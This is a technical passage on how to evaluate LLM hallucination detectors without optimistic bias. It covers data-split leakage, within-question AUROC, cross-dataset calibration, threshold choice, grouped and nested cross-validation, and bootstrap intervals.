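Even with a question-level split, a high AUROC can mean that a detector separates hard questions from easy ones rather than false answers from true ones. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. The LLM gets nine answers right on one question and one right on the other. A certainty score, where higher means more likely to be correct, is 1 for every answer to the easier question and 0 for every answer to the harder one. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5 for each question separately, so the score can't help anyone choose the right answer to either question.

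Within-question AUROC detects this by comparing hallucinated answers only with correct answers to the same question. It counts ties as half and ignores questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. Zhou and colleagues give every remaining question equal weight. Sharma and colleagues pool the pairs, so a question with five answers of each kind contributes 25 pairs, while one with nine of one kind and one of the other contributes nine. A detector such as semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score, so it always gets 0.5.

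The pooled and within-question measures are related by a formula from Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of pairs (one hallucinated and one correct answer) in which both answers are to the same question. (This holds for the version of within-question AUROC that pools the pairs.) In the example with two questions, 18 of the 100 pairs are of this kind, and the score gets half credit for them. It puts 81 of the other 82 in the right order, which makes 90 in total.

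With more questions, $\lambda$ becomes very small. If 100 questions have five hallucinated and five correct answers each, only 2,500 of the 250,000 pairs, or 1%, come from the same question. Ordering all 2,500 wrongly instead of correctly would lower a detector's pooled AUROC by only 0.01. If a dataset has only one answer per question, $\lambda$ is 0, and pooled AUROC can't show whether the detector responds to the answer at all.

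Bulut studied 192,000 attempts at problems by DeepSeek-R1, an LLM trained for reasoning, and found that a measure of problem difficulty alone, which ignored the attempt itself, had an AUROC of 0.873. Difficulty can be estimated from the share of other attempts at the same problem that succeeded, and a classifier can memorise this share from an answer-level split. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first four word-pieces of the reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem.

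Within questions, the three detectors Sharma and colleagues tested do much better than that. Each cell gives the pooled AUROC, then the within-question AUROC, both with a question-level split.

| LLM and dataset | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.775, 0.678 | 0.854, 0.785 | 0.878, 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.799, 0.827 | 0.828, 0.819 | 0.879, 0.881 |
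| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.796, 0.678 | 0.891, 0.835 | 0.892, 0.827 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.750, 0.759 | 0.794, 0.805 | 0.825, 0.813 |

On TruthfulQA, all three detectors score lower within questions than on the pooled answers. HARP drops the most, by about 0.10 to 0.12, so more of its pooled score than of the others' comes from differences between questions. On TyDiQA-GP, where the LLM receives a passage containing the answer, the within-question and pooled scores are nearly equal. The within-question scores are less precise because they depend on few questions. On TruthfulQA, each test set has about 2,000 usable pairs from at most about 200 questions, and HARP's result for LLaMA has a standard deviation of 0.08.

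Other studies find a weaker signal within questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports 0.650 and 0.637 for hidden-state probes on two LLMs, with about 1,000 mixed questions each. The probe did worse within questions than overall on every dataset. Counting how often the LLM gave each answer worked about as well as the probe. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of an LLM's certainty on five LLMs, and all four were better at identifying easy questions than right answers. On one LLM, GPT-OSS-20B, all four were close to chance within questions.

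A detector can also rely on shortcuts to tell apart answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on 73 held-out pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of them, but a simple model based on word frequencies did so in 75%. In a larger set of pairs, the wrong answer usually committed to a result earlier than the right one. The probe was right on 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer committed earlier, and on only 52% of the others. A similar shortcut may have raised the LOTUS results, because Sharma and colleagues label answers partly with ROUGE, which is sensitive to length.

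Sharma and colleagues report within-question AUROC only for the question-level split. Reporting it for an answer-level split would have helped show what the detectors memorise, because recognising the question alone leaves it at 0.5, but memorising particular answers raises it. If training includes one "Sydney" labelled wrong and one "Canberra" labelled right, a classifier can recall both labels when the LLM repeats those answers, so within-question AUROC can't replace a question-level split. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which short or templated answers produced identical or nearly identical averages of the hidden states. When these fell on both sides of a split, a probe had an AUROC close to 1.0 even in a control designed to contain no useful information.

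Whether a low within-question AUROC is a defect depends on how the detector is used. A warning that the LLM often gets similar questions wrong helps someone who has only one answer, but it doesn't help a program pick the best of ten answers to the same question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) treats such information about the question as a shortcut, for example when a detector merely learns which subjects the LLM is weak in. Such a detector can still be useful, as long as the mix of subjects in use resembles the mix in the test.

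### When the overlap makes no difference

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found that keeping related examples on the same side of the split had almost no effect. They gave LLMs multi-step arithmetic problems and sometimes replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, for instance by adding two numbers that should have been multiplied. A linear probe on the hidden states had to detect whether the context contained such an error. The data came from 500 base problems, each in a clean version and one or more corrupted versions.

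Ordinary cross-validation can put the clean version of a problem in the training set and a corrupted version in the test set. Goel and colleagues compared it with grouped cross-validation, which keeps all versions of a problem together. They tested four LLMs, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. The AUROC was between 0.991 and 0.997 with ordinary cross-validation and between 0.992 and 0.998 with grouped cross-validation. The two methods differed by at most 0.003 in each case, and neither was consistently higher.

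Two features of the experiment explain this. Every problem appears with both labels, so recognising a problem doesn't reveal whether a given version is corrupted. The error is also so easy to detect from the hidden states that memorisation could hardly have improved the score. Goel and colleagues found further support for the second explanation when they trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on a fifth. Its AUROC was above 0.91 for every combination of LLM and error type.

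This is good evidence that shared problems can be harmless, but the task is easier than detecting hallucinations. The same probe couldn't predict whether an error in the context would lead the LLM to a wrong final answer (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). Predicting wrong answers is closer to what a hallucination detector has to do, and the answer-level split could have raised the score much more on that task.

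### When related examples have opposite labels

Overlap can even lower a score below chance. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a linear probe to detect whether a passage contradicts what an LLM has learned. The training data came from NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. For example, a passage that names Canberra as Australia's capital might appear once unchanged, labeled "no conflict", and once with Sydney in place of Canberra, labeled "conflict".

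When Yen split the 852 rows at random, many test rows had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label. A probe that relies on similarity gives such a test row its near-copy's label, which is always wrong. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 0.244 on the random split, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.56 when Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split. The layer therefore held little usable information, and the random split pushed its accuracy well below chance. With both versions kept together, accuracy at the best layer was about 0.88. Yen concludes that accuracy on a leaky split is no basis for choosing a layer.

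Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, reports errors that made one probe's accuracy look too high and another's too low. Both linear probes used an LLM's hidden states to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. One used the difference between the replies, and the other classified each reply separately. The first version of the paper tested both on rows derived from pairs that were also in the training data, and reported accuracies of 84.5% for the difference probe and 21.75% for the single-reply probe. With each pair kept entirely in either the training or the test data, and some further corrections, the accuracies were about 61% and 55%.

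The single replies resemble the NQ-Swap rows because both replies in a pair follow the same conversation, but one is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The data for the other probe had no such reversal, and Kirin compares its test to an exam set from the homework. The error also led the first version to conclude that the LLM represents preference as a comparison between replies, because the probe on single replies did worse than chance. The corrected version withdraws that evidence.

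### Agreement between labels and strength of the signal

Whether recall helps depends on the correlation between the labels of two different answers to the same question. If an LLM nearly always gets some questions right and others wrong, the correlation is positive, and the label of one answer is a good guide to the next. Suppose instead that each question has $n$ answers and that exactly the same number of them are hallucinated for every question. The labels for a question then always add up to the same total, so one hallucinated answer leaves fewer among the rest, and the correlation is

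$$-\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

With pairs of opposite labels, as in NQ-Swap, this correlation is −1. With ten answers, five of them hallucinated, it is only −0.11, but a classifier that recalled the labels of the other nine answers and followed the majority would still be wrong every time, because five of those nine have the opposite label from the test answer.

The base problems that Goel and colleagues used also appear with both labels, yet their scores didn't fall. Their signal was stronger, so their probe could fit the training labels by detecting the errors themselves, without relying much on features of individual problems. At layer 8 in Yen's experiment, the real signal was weak, and the scores depended mostly on similarity to a training row.

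| Effect of the overlap on the score | Labels of related answers | Signal in the answer itself | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it | Mostly agree | Weak or moderate | The three detectors tested by Sharma and colleagues |
| Barely changes it | Agree or differ | Nearly perfect | The error probe of Goel and colleagues |
| Lowers it | Mostly differ | Weak | The layer-8 probe of Yen |

The first and last rows also require that the classifier can recognise related answers. If it can't, as in Shulman's simulation without an offset, the score hardly changes whatever the labels are.

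Most hallucination datasets with several sampled answers per question belong in the first row, because questions differ in difficulty and detectors are far from perfect. But a researcher can accidentally reverse the effect by balancing a dataset with one correct and one hallucinated answer to each question. An answer-level split then tends to lower a weak detector's score, although the same split would have raised it on all ten answers. If a dataset mixes such pairs with questions that have mostly one label, the two effects can cancel, so similar scores under both splits don't prove that a classifier has memorised nothing.

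## How different the calibration questions need to be

Even with a question-level split, the calibration set can contain a paraphrase of a test question. Other calibration questions may be about the same person as a test question, or may only come from the same dataset. In cross-dataset calibration, they come from a different dataset. All of these count as different questions, but some reveal much more than others about whether the LLM will get the test question right.

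### Paraphrases in randomly split datasets

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, looked for test questions that paraphrase training questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions (another set of search-engine questions). The creators of these datasets had split them at random, and no question appears twice in the same words. For 1,000 test questions from each dataset, Lewis and colleagues listed up to 50 training questions with similar answers, and annotators checked whether any was a paraphrase. They found one for 32.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions.

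In a sample of 100 matching pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words, as in "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Five were much harder to spot. In one, the first question asks which North Sea island St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived on. The second asks for the island where Aidan founded a monastery, and adds that a 1970s folk-rock band has the same name. A filter that looks for similar wording would miss this pair.

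Lewis and colleagues tested question-answering systems, not hallucination detectors. One was BART, a language model they trained to answer from memory. On Natural Questions, it got 67.6% right when the training set contained a paraphrase of the question, 10.2% when a training question merely had the same answer, and 0.8% otherwise. A program that copied the answer to the most similar training question got 69.4% of the paraphrased questions right. Part of BART's gap may come from difficulty, because questions that people ask repeatedly tend to be about well-known things. But its score of almost zero on new questions with new answers suggests that BART mostly repeated answers from its training set, and a hallucination classifier could repeat labels in the same way.

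The larger a detector's calibration set, the more test questions are likely to have a paraphrase in it. Natural Questions has 79,168 training questions, and a test question with any paraphrases among them has 2.8 on average. If a researcher draws 400 training questions at random to set a threshold, about 0.5% of the test questions will have a paraphrase among the 400. With 10,000, the share is about 10%. Near-duplicates are therefore a problem mainly for classifiers with large training sets.

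Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, sorted test questions more finely. They broke each question into its question word, verb, named entities and other parts. Some test questions have a paraphrase in training. Others combine parts that all appear in training, but never together in one question. A third group contains a name that doesn't appear in training. A program sorted the questions first, and people then corrected its mistakes. For example, the program treated "what is the corporate tax rate in great britain" as a new combination, although the training set has a question about the rate of corporation tax in the UK.

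The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions for two systems. T5-11B answers from memory, and FiD first retrieves passages from Wikipedia.

| System | Paraphrase in training | New combination | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| FiD | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |

Both systems do far worse on questions without a paraphrase. Among those questions, the more different ones aren't always harder, since FiD does better on new names than on new combinations of familiar parts.

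These systems have to produce the exact answer, so a loosely related training question helps them little. A hallucination detector only has to predict whether the LLM is right or wrong, and for that it may be enough to learn that the LLM usually makes mistakes about a certain person.

### Questions about the same person

ScientistQA can be used to test this because it has several questions about each person. Each question describes a scientist and offers two names to choose from. *When the Wrong Key Wins* never puts the same question on both sides of the split, but one version of its comparison allows different questions about the same person on both sides. The main results cover only questions where a separate check had shown that the LLM knew the relevant facts. For Llama 3.1 8B, that leaves 1,077 questions covering 335 people.

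One detector is an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) that takes the LLM's hidden state as input. The other blanks out two words of the question at a time and measures how far each change shifts the LLM's preference between the two names. It then deletes the most influential pair and repeats the procedure. A logistic regression computes a score from these measurements and a compressed version of the hidden states. The table gives the AUROC of both detectors.

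| LLM | MLP, people kept apart | MLP, people on both sides | Word-blanking detector, people kept apart | Word-blanking detector, people on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.765 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Mistral | 0.681 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Qwen | 0.713 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.887 |

The MLP gains between 0.14 and 0.19 when the same people can appear in both the calibration and test questions, while the word-blanking detector gains between 0.01 and 0.03. With Mistral, this difference makes the worse detector look like the better one. On the full dataset, which includes questions where the LLM lacks the facts, the MLP gains between 0.18 and 0.22 and the word-blanking detector between 0.03 and 0.05.

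This is probably because the LLM is more reliable about some scientists than others, and its hidden state reflects who the question is about. The MLP can then learn which scientists the LLM gets wrong, much as a classifier can memorise the usual label of a single question. The word-blanking detector relies more on how the LLM responds to changes in the question, which reveals less about the person.

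But the two detectors also differ in their classifiers. The word-blanking detector compresses its input to 127 numbers and uses a heavily restricted logistic regression, so it is less able to memorise people. Another experiment in the paper suggests the classifier matters less than the input. When the same people appeared in both the calibration and test questions, an MLP on the word-blanking measurements scored at most 0.03 higher than the logistic regression on the full dataset. If the classifier's flexibility were the main cause, the MLP should have gained much more from the overlap.

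The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. The MLP's score on Llama with people kept apart is 0.765 in the paper's table but 0.730 in its text. The text also describes the comparison for Mistral and Qwen as incomplete, although the table includes it. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation when they kept people apart and a single held-out set otherwise. This difference could change a score by a few hundredths, but it is very unlikely to change scores by 0.14 or more on all three LLMs.

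A question-level split permits all of this overlap. In this experiment, the MLP gained more from overlapping people than any of the three detectors that Sharma and colleagues tested gained on average from overlapping questions. If users will ask about other people, the split has to keep all questions about the same person on the same side.

### New subjects and new formats

The same researchers also trained detectors on ScientistQA and applied them unchanged to 849 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. These questions have the same format as ScientistQA's, with two names to choose from. The word-blanking detector had an AUROC of 0.931, while three classifiers based on hidden states had 0.677, 0.606 and 0.471.

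So calibration on one subject can work well on another, at least for some detectors. The 0.931 is higher than the detector's score on ScientistQA itself. The researchers suspect that the new questions are easier for it, because the LLM knows both candidates in every question and many of the subjects are famous. In cross-dataset comparisons generally, when the test set changes along with the calibration set, the difference between two scores no longer measures optimism.

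The word-blanking detector lost more when the format changed too. Trained on TriviaQA and tested on the reading test DROP, it had an average AUROC of 0.72 across three LLMs, compared with 0.93 when trained on other DROP questions. Both scores are on DROP, so the difference is due to the change in training dataset.

### ReDeEP with settings from another dataset

A detector doesn't need thousands of fitted parameters to transfer badly. *ReDeEP* (2024) describes a detector for LLMs that answer from documents placed in the prompt, where a hallucination is a claim that the documents don't support. It combines two measurements. The external context score $E$ shows how closely the answer matches the parts of the documents to which the LLM attends. The parametric knowledge score $P$ shows how much a layer changes the LLM's prediction of the next word using knowledge stored in its weights. The detector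 score is

$$H = \alpha\sum_{l\in F} P^{\,l} - \beta\sum_{(l,h)\in A} E^{\,l,h},$$

where $F$ is a set of layers, $A$ is a set of attention heads (the components that move information between words), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights.

The choice of layers, heads and weights can change the order of the scores, and changing the threshold cannot correct a bad order.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) ran ReDeEP on LLaMA-3 8B with settings tuned separately on two datasets, RAGTruth and Dolly. The table gives the AUROC.

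| Test set | Settings tuned on RAGTruth | Settings tuned on Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.754 | 0.723 |
| Dolly | 0.501 | 0.622 |

Using settings from the other dataset lowers performance by 0.03 on RAGTruth and by 0.12 on Dolly, where the detector becomes no better than chance. But F1 on Dolly falls only from 0.584 to 0.541, because the detector's threshold is so low that it still flags 87% of the hallucinated answers, along with many correct ones.

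The 0.12 may be somewhat too high. Dubanowska and colleagues note that ReDeEP's developers used all of Dolly as a test set. If the Dolly settings came from those same answers, oracle tuning raised the 0.622, and a user with a few labelled Dolly answers would score somewhat lower.

### A rule that looks only at the task

The loss on RAGTruth is probably small because a detector can score well there by recognising the task, rather than because detectors transfer well. RAGTruth mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and writing a description of a business from structured data. LLMs hallucinate far more often in the business descriptions. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tested a rule that flags every description and accepts everything else. With LLaMA-2 7B, the rule had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.733 for the version of ReDeEP that scores individual word-pieces. With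 LLaMA-2 13B, the figures were 0.809 and 0.818.

The published precision and recall figures for LLaMA-2 7B fit a test set of 150 answers per task, including 123 hallucinated descriptions, 52 hallucinated answers to questions and 51 hallucinated summaries. The rule then flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and 27 of the 224 correct ones (12.1%). If a detector gives only two different scores, its AUROC is

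$$\frac{1 + \text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.544 - 0.121}{2} \approx 0.712 .$$

ReDeEP does much worse within each task than its overall AUROC of 0.73 suggests. Its AUROC is 0.636 for answers to questions, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for descriptions, where reversing its scores would improve it. About 27% of the pairs of one hallucinated and one correct response come from the same task, and ReDeEP orders only 55% of these correctly. To reach 0.73 overall, it must order about 80% of the pairs from different tasks correctly, and the rule that looks only at the task gets 79% of those right.

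A question-level split doesn't remove this shortcut. The businesses in the test set can all be new, but their descriptions still belong to the same task, and the LLM hallucinates about as often in that task on both sides of the split. The task is easy to recognise because its prompts contain JSON data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the LLM's last layer to recognise the task, and it did so perfectly on the test set.

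The shortcut could explain why settings chosen on Dolly work fairly well on RAGTruth. Many different settings may score the business descriptions higher than the other tasks, and that alone brings the AUROC above 0.7. Conversely, settings that did well on RAGTruth by separating its tasks would have little to separate on Dolly.

Users already know which task they gave the LLM, so they need a detector only to tell good descriptions from bad ones. The scores within each task are the only ones that measure how well it does this.

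Classifiers trained on RAGTruth also fail on SQuAD. With LLaMA-2 7B, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.514, a random forest 0.503 and the Azaria-Mitchell classifier 0.552. Training the logistic regression only on RAGTruth's question-answering task, the closest match to SQuAD, gave 0.509, so the mix of tasks can't be the only problem. Differences in labelling may also contribute. People marked the hallucinations in RAGTruth, whereas an LLM judge compared each SQuAD answer with a reference, so what was labelled an error may differ between the two datasets.

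### How the hallucination rate moves the best threshold

Even a detector that ranks answers equally well on two datasets may need a different threshold on each. Suppose that its scores for correct answers are normally distributed around 0.4 and its scores for hallucinated answers around 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its AUROC is 0.92, regardless of how many answers are hallucinated. But if a share $\pi$ of the answers is hallucinated, the threshold with the highest accuracy is

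$$t = 0.5 + 0.05\,\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The best threshold is the score at which an answer is equally likely to be hallucinated or correct. When hallucinations are common, even an answer with a fairly low score is probably hallucinated, so the best threshold is lower.

According to Dubanowska and colleagues, LLaMA-3 8B hallucinates in 88% of RAGTruth's business descriptions and 22% of its summaries. The table applies these two rates to the invented detector.

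| Hallucination rate | Best threshold | Accuracy with it | Accuracy with the other task's best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.40 | 92% | 68% |
| 22% | 0.56 | 88% | 61% |

With the wrong threshold, the detector is less accurate than simply giving every output the same label. Flagging every description would be right 88% of the time, and accepting every summary would be right 78% of the time.

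Calibrating on different questions from the same dataset largely avoids this problem. If 22% of all summaries are hallucinated, the rate in a random sample of 400 has a standard error of about two percentage points. A difference of that size moves the best threshold by less than 0.01. This is one reason thresholds transfer well within a dataset.

Changing the LLM can have a larger effect than changing the task. Given the same prompts, GPT-4 hallucinated in 28% of the business descriptions and LLaMA-2 13B in 95%. If the score distributions stayed the same, the best threshold would be 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.35 for LLaMA-2 13B.

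The damage depends on how the researcher chooses the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.56 flags 5% of the correct answers at either hallucination rate, so a researcher who wants a 5% false-alarm rate can use it for both. But users can trust a flag less at the lower rate, because only 78% of the flagged answers are hallucinated when the hallucination rate is 22%, compared with 99% when it is 88%.

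### For and against calibrating on another dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend that researchers train or tune a detector on one dataset and test it on another. Their recommendation also covers methods such as ReDeEP, which need no training but depend on settings chosen for each dataset.

Testing on another dataset removes most paraphrases, shared people and dataset-specific shortcuts, and it can expose shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Dubanowska and colleagues also recommend comparing detectors with simple rules, like the one that flags every business description, but a researcher can write such a rule only after suspecting the shortcut. Many papers present their methods as detectors of hallucinations in general, and testing on another dataset suits that claim. It is also realistic for users who have no labelled answers of their own and must use the settings a detector comes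 with.

The objection to such a test is that it measures transfer, which many users don't need. A bank that wants to check an LLM's answers about its own products can label a few hundred of them and tune the detector on those. On SQuAD with LLaMA-2 7B, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.686 when Dubanowska and colleagues trained it on other SQuAD answers, compared with 0.514 when they trained it on RAGTruth. For the random forest, the figures were 0.658 and 0.503. If the bank saw only the lower figures, it would conclude that hidden states are useless for its purpose, even though they contain a moderate signal it could use.

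The higher figures may be somewhat inflated, because Dubanowska and colleagues report results for the best layer. But picking the best layer should add a few hundredths at most, and the gap for logistic regression is 0.17, so most of that gap is a real loss from learning on the wrong data.

The objection is convincing for a user with labels from the target domain, who gets the better estimate by calibrating on different questions from that domain. The user still has to keep related questions together and report each task separately, or the ScientistQA and RAGTruth problems remain. Dubanowska and colleagues are right to ask for a second dataset to support a claim that a detector works on hallucinations in general, but one pair of datasets isn't enough. In the comparisons above that keep the test set fixed, calibrating on another dataset lowered AUROC by between 0.03 and 0.21, and for ReDeEP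 the drop depended heavily on which dataset was used for calibration.

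## Protocols that reduce the optimism

A benchmark builder can avoid most of the optimism by deciding which answers belong together before dividing the data, and by settling on a configuration before looking at the test set. This procedure does both:

```
group   answers by question, then merge paraphrases and shared entities
split   whole groups into training, calibration and test (60/20/20)
list    every configuration to try, and the target false-alarm rate
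for each configuration in the list:
    fit it on the training set
    compute its AUROC on the calibration set
keep    the configuration with the highest calibration AUROC
set     its threshold on the correct answers in the calibration set
freeze  the configuration, including the threshold
test    once, and report that result
```

Suppose an LLM answers 1,000 questions ten times each and hallucinates in 30% of its answers. Some questions are paraphrases of each other and others ask about the same person, so the questions form 700 groups. The builder divides the groups into training, calibration and test sets of about 600, 200 and 200 questions, or 6,000, 2,000 and 2,000 labelled answers. The detector is a classifier on hidden states. Five candidate layers and four strengths of the penalty that limits overfitting give 20 possible configurations.

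The winning configuration has an AUROC of 0.82 on the calibration set. The builder sets the threshold so that the detector flags 140 of the 1,400 correct calibration answers, a false-alarm rate of 10%. On the test set, the AUROC is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 12%. (These results are invented.) The builder reports the test figures because 0.82 is the best of 20 scores and therefore partly luck. Switching to another configuration because it would have reached 0.81 on the test set would be oracle tuning.

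The builder needs to set the threshold on answers that the classifier wasn't trained on. A classifier with thousands of coefficients tends to give its training answers extreme scores, so a threshold that separates those well may be far off for new answers. If a detector has nothing to fit, the builder can use the questions that would have gone to training for calibration instead.

### Finding the groups

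Grouping is the hardest step to automate. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) describe a method they used when evaluating their own detector of prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in text to hijack an LLM). They break each prompt into overlapping five-character pieces and link two prompts if the pieces they share make up at least about 80% of the distinct pieces in the two prompts combined. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three go into one group.

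This works for long prompts that differ by a few words, but the cut-off is too strict for short questions. The two Natural Questions versions of the question about Max's voice in *A Goofy Movie* share only 24 of 39 pieces, or 62%, so the method would normally treat them as unrelated. A builder with short questions needs a lower cut-off or a comparison of meanings, followed by a manual check of the closest pairs. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that their method misses heavy paraphrasing and plan to add a comparison of meanings.

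Linking questions by entity, by contrast, groups too many of them together. If any shared name links two questions, one about Canberra and the Australian parliament is linked to one about the parliament and Queen Victoria, and soon most of the dataset is a single group. It is safer to link questions only by their main subject, such as the scientist a question describes.

### Cross-validation for small datasets

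With only 100 questions, a 20% test set contains 20, too few for a useful estimate. In grouped five-fold cross-validation, the builder divides the groups into five folds of about 20 questions each, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every fold has been the test set. But a builder who runs 20 configurations this way and reports the one with the best average has tuned on the test answers.

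Nested cross-validation prevents this with a second loop inside the first. For each outer test fold, the builder splits the other 80 questions into four inner folds. The builder runs all 20 configurations on the inner folds, picks the one with the best average, refits it on the 80 questions and tests it on the 20 that weren't used to choose it. This takes 20 × 4 × 5 = 400 fits plus five refits, compared with 100 fits for the simple version.

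The five outer folds may pick five different configurations, so the result estimates how well the tuning procedure works rather than any single configuration. To choose a configuration to deploy, the builder runs the inner loop once more on all 100 questions. The finished detector will probably perform slightly better than the estimate, since it trains on 100 questions instead of 80.

Both the inner and outer loops have to keep groups together. If the outer folds split groups, the reported score is too high. If only the inner folds split them, the reported score is still fair, but the inner loop favours configurations that memorise well, and these do worse on new questions.

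The folds should also contain similar shares of hallucinated answers. Goehausen and Sousa first compared an ordinary split that balanced the labels with a grouped split that did not. They later realised that the difference between the two scores reflected unbalanced labels as well as shared groups, and switched to a grouped split that also balances the labels.

Each fold produces its own classifier, so the same score may mean different things in different folds. Suppose one fold gives its two hallucinated answers 0.9 and 0.8 and its two correct ones 0.7 and 0.6, with a threshold of 0.75. Another gives its hallucinated answers 0.5 and 0.4 and its correct ones 0.3 and 0.2, with a threshold of 0.35. Both folds classify every answer correctly and have an AUROC of 1. But if the builder pools the raw scores, the hallucinated answer scores higher in only 12 of the 16 pairs of hallucinated and correct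 answers, so the AUROC falls to 0.75, and no single threshold classifies more than six of the eight answers correctly. The builder should therefore apply each fold's own threshold and compute accuracy or the false-alarm rate from the pooled flags. For AUROC, the builder should compute it within each fold and average the results.

Goehausen and Sousa selected a different threshold on each of five folds: 0.65, 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.55. The highest is more than three times the lowest, although they describe the values as tightly clustered. F1 hardly varied, staying between 98.5% and 98.7%. Their detector probably gives few prompts a score in the middle of the range, so many thresholds work about equally well. A weaker detector, with more scores in the middle, would be more sensitive to the choice of threshold.

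### How many labels

A false-alarm rate depends only on the correct answers. If a builder sets the threshold for a rate of 10% on $N$ independent correct answers, the standard error of that rate is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / N}$, which is 0.021 for 200 answers. Several answers to one question contain less information. With $m$ correct answers per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between the verdicts on them, $N$ answers are worth only

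$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The table shows four ways to collect 200 correct answers, with a correlation of 0.8.

| Questions | Correct answers per question | Effective number | Standard error of the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 2 | 111 | 0.028 |
| 40 | 5 | 48 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 10 | 24 | 0.061 |

With 20 questions, a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms could easily give 2% or 20%. Grading more answers to the same questions can't solve this, because the effective number of answers here can't exceed 25, the number of questions divided by the correlation.

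A builder with a fixed labelling budget should label more questions rather than more answers per question. A standard error of 0.01 requires 900 correct answers, each to a different question. If the LLM hallucinates 30% of the time, the builder must label about 1,290 questions to get them. Each new question also needs its own reference answer, whereas another answer to an old question can reuse the existing one. A builder who also wants to report within-question AUROC needs several answers to at least some of the questions.

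For AUROC, the number of answers in the rarer class matters most. The formula from Hanley and McNeil gives these standard errors for a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80:

| Hallucinated answers | Correct answers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.022 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 40 | 360 | 0.043 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 20 | 380 | 0.060 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 3,800 | 0.060 | 0.68 to 0.92 |

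The last two rows are almost identical, so 3,420 extra correct answers help very little when only 20 answers are hallucinated. Someone testing a very accurate LLM might have to label thousands of answers to find enough hallucinations.

The estimate is even less precise when one class is rare and questions are repeated. If the roughly 280 correct answers in Sharma and colleagues' NQ-Open test sets for Qwen were independent, an AUROC of 0.79 would have a standard error of about 0.01, but the measured standard deviation is more than 0.05. Some of this variation comes from retraining the detector on different questions each time, but much of it probably arises because the 280 answers come from a small number of questions.

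### Resampling whole questions

Such formulas are awkward when questions have different numbers of answers and the correlation is unknown. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data many times, avoids both problems if the builder redraws questions instead of answers. The builder draws 200 questions at random with replacement from a test set of 200 and keeps all answers to each one, counting a question twice if it is drawn twice. The builder then computes the AUROC on this sample, repeats the whole process 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the test set contains linked questions, the builder draws whole groups of them instead of single questions.

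Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026) group their test data by video in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*. Their benchmark, VidHalLoc, pairs a true statement about a video with a false one that differs in a single detail, such as people riding horses through shallow water versus leading them. A detector gets credit only if it accepts the true statement and rejects the false one. The 800 test pairs come from 436 videos, and the bootstrap redraws each video with all its pairs. The best of the four dedicated detectors, FIFA, gets 34.6% of the pairs right, with an interval of 31.3% to 38.0%. Treating the pairs as independent would give 31.3% to 37.9%. The grouping hardly matters here because there are fewer than two pairs per video, and getting one pair right evidently has little to do with getting another from the same video right. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.8 between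 them, the grouped interval would be almost three times as wide as one that treated the answers as independent.

To compare two detectors, the builder should score both on the same questions in each redraw and record the difference between their scores. An unusually hard draw then lowers both scores, so it has little effect on the difference.

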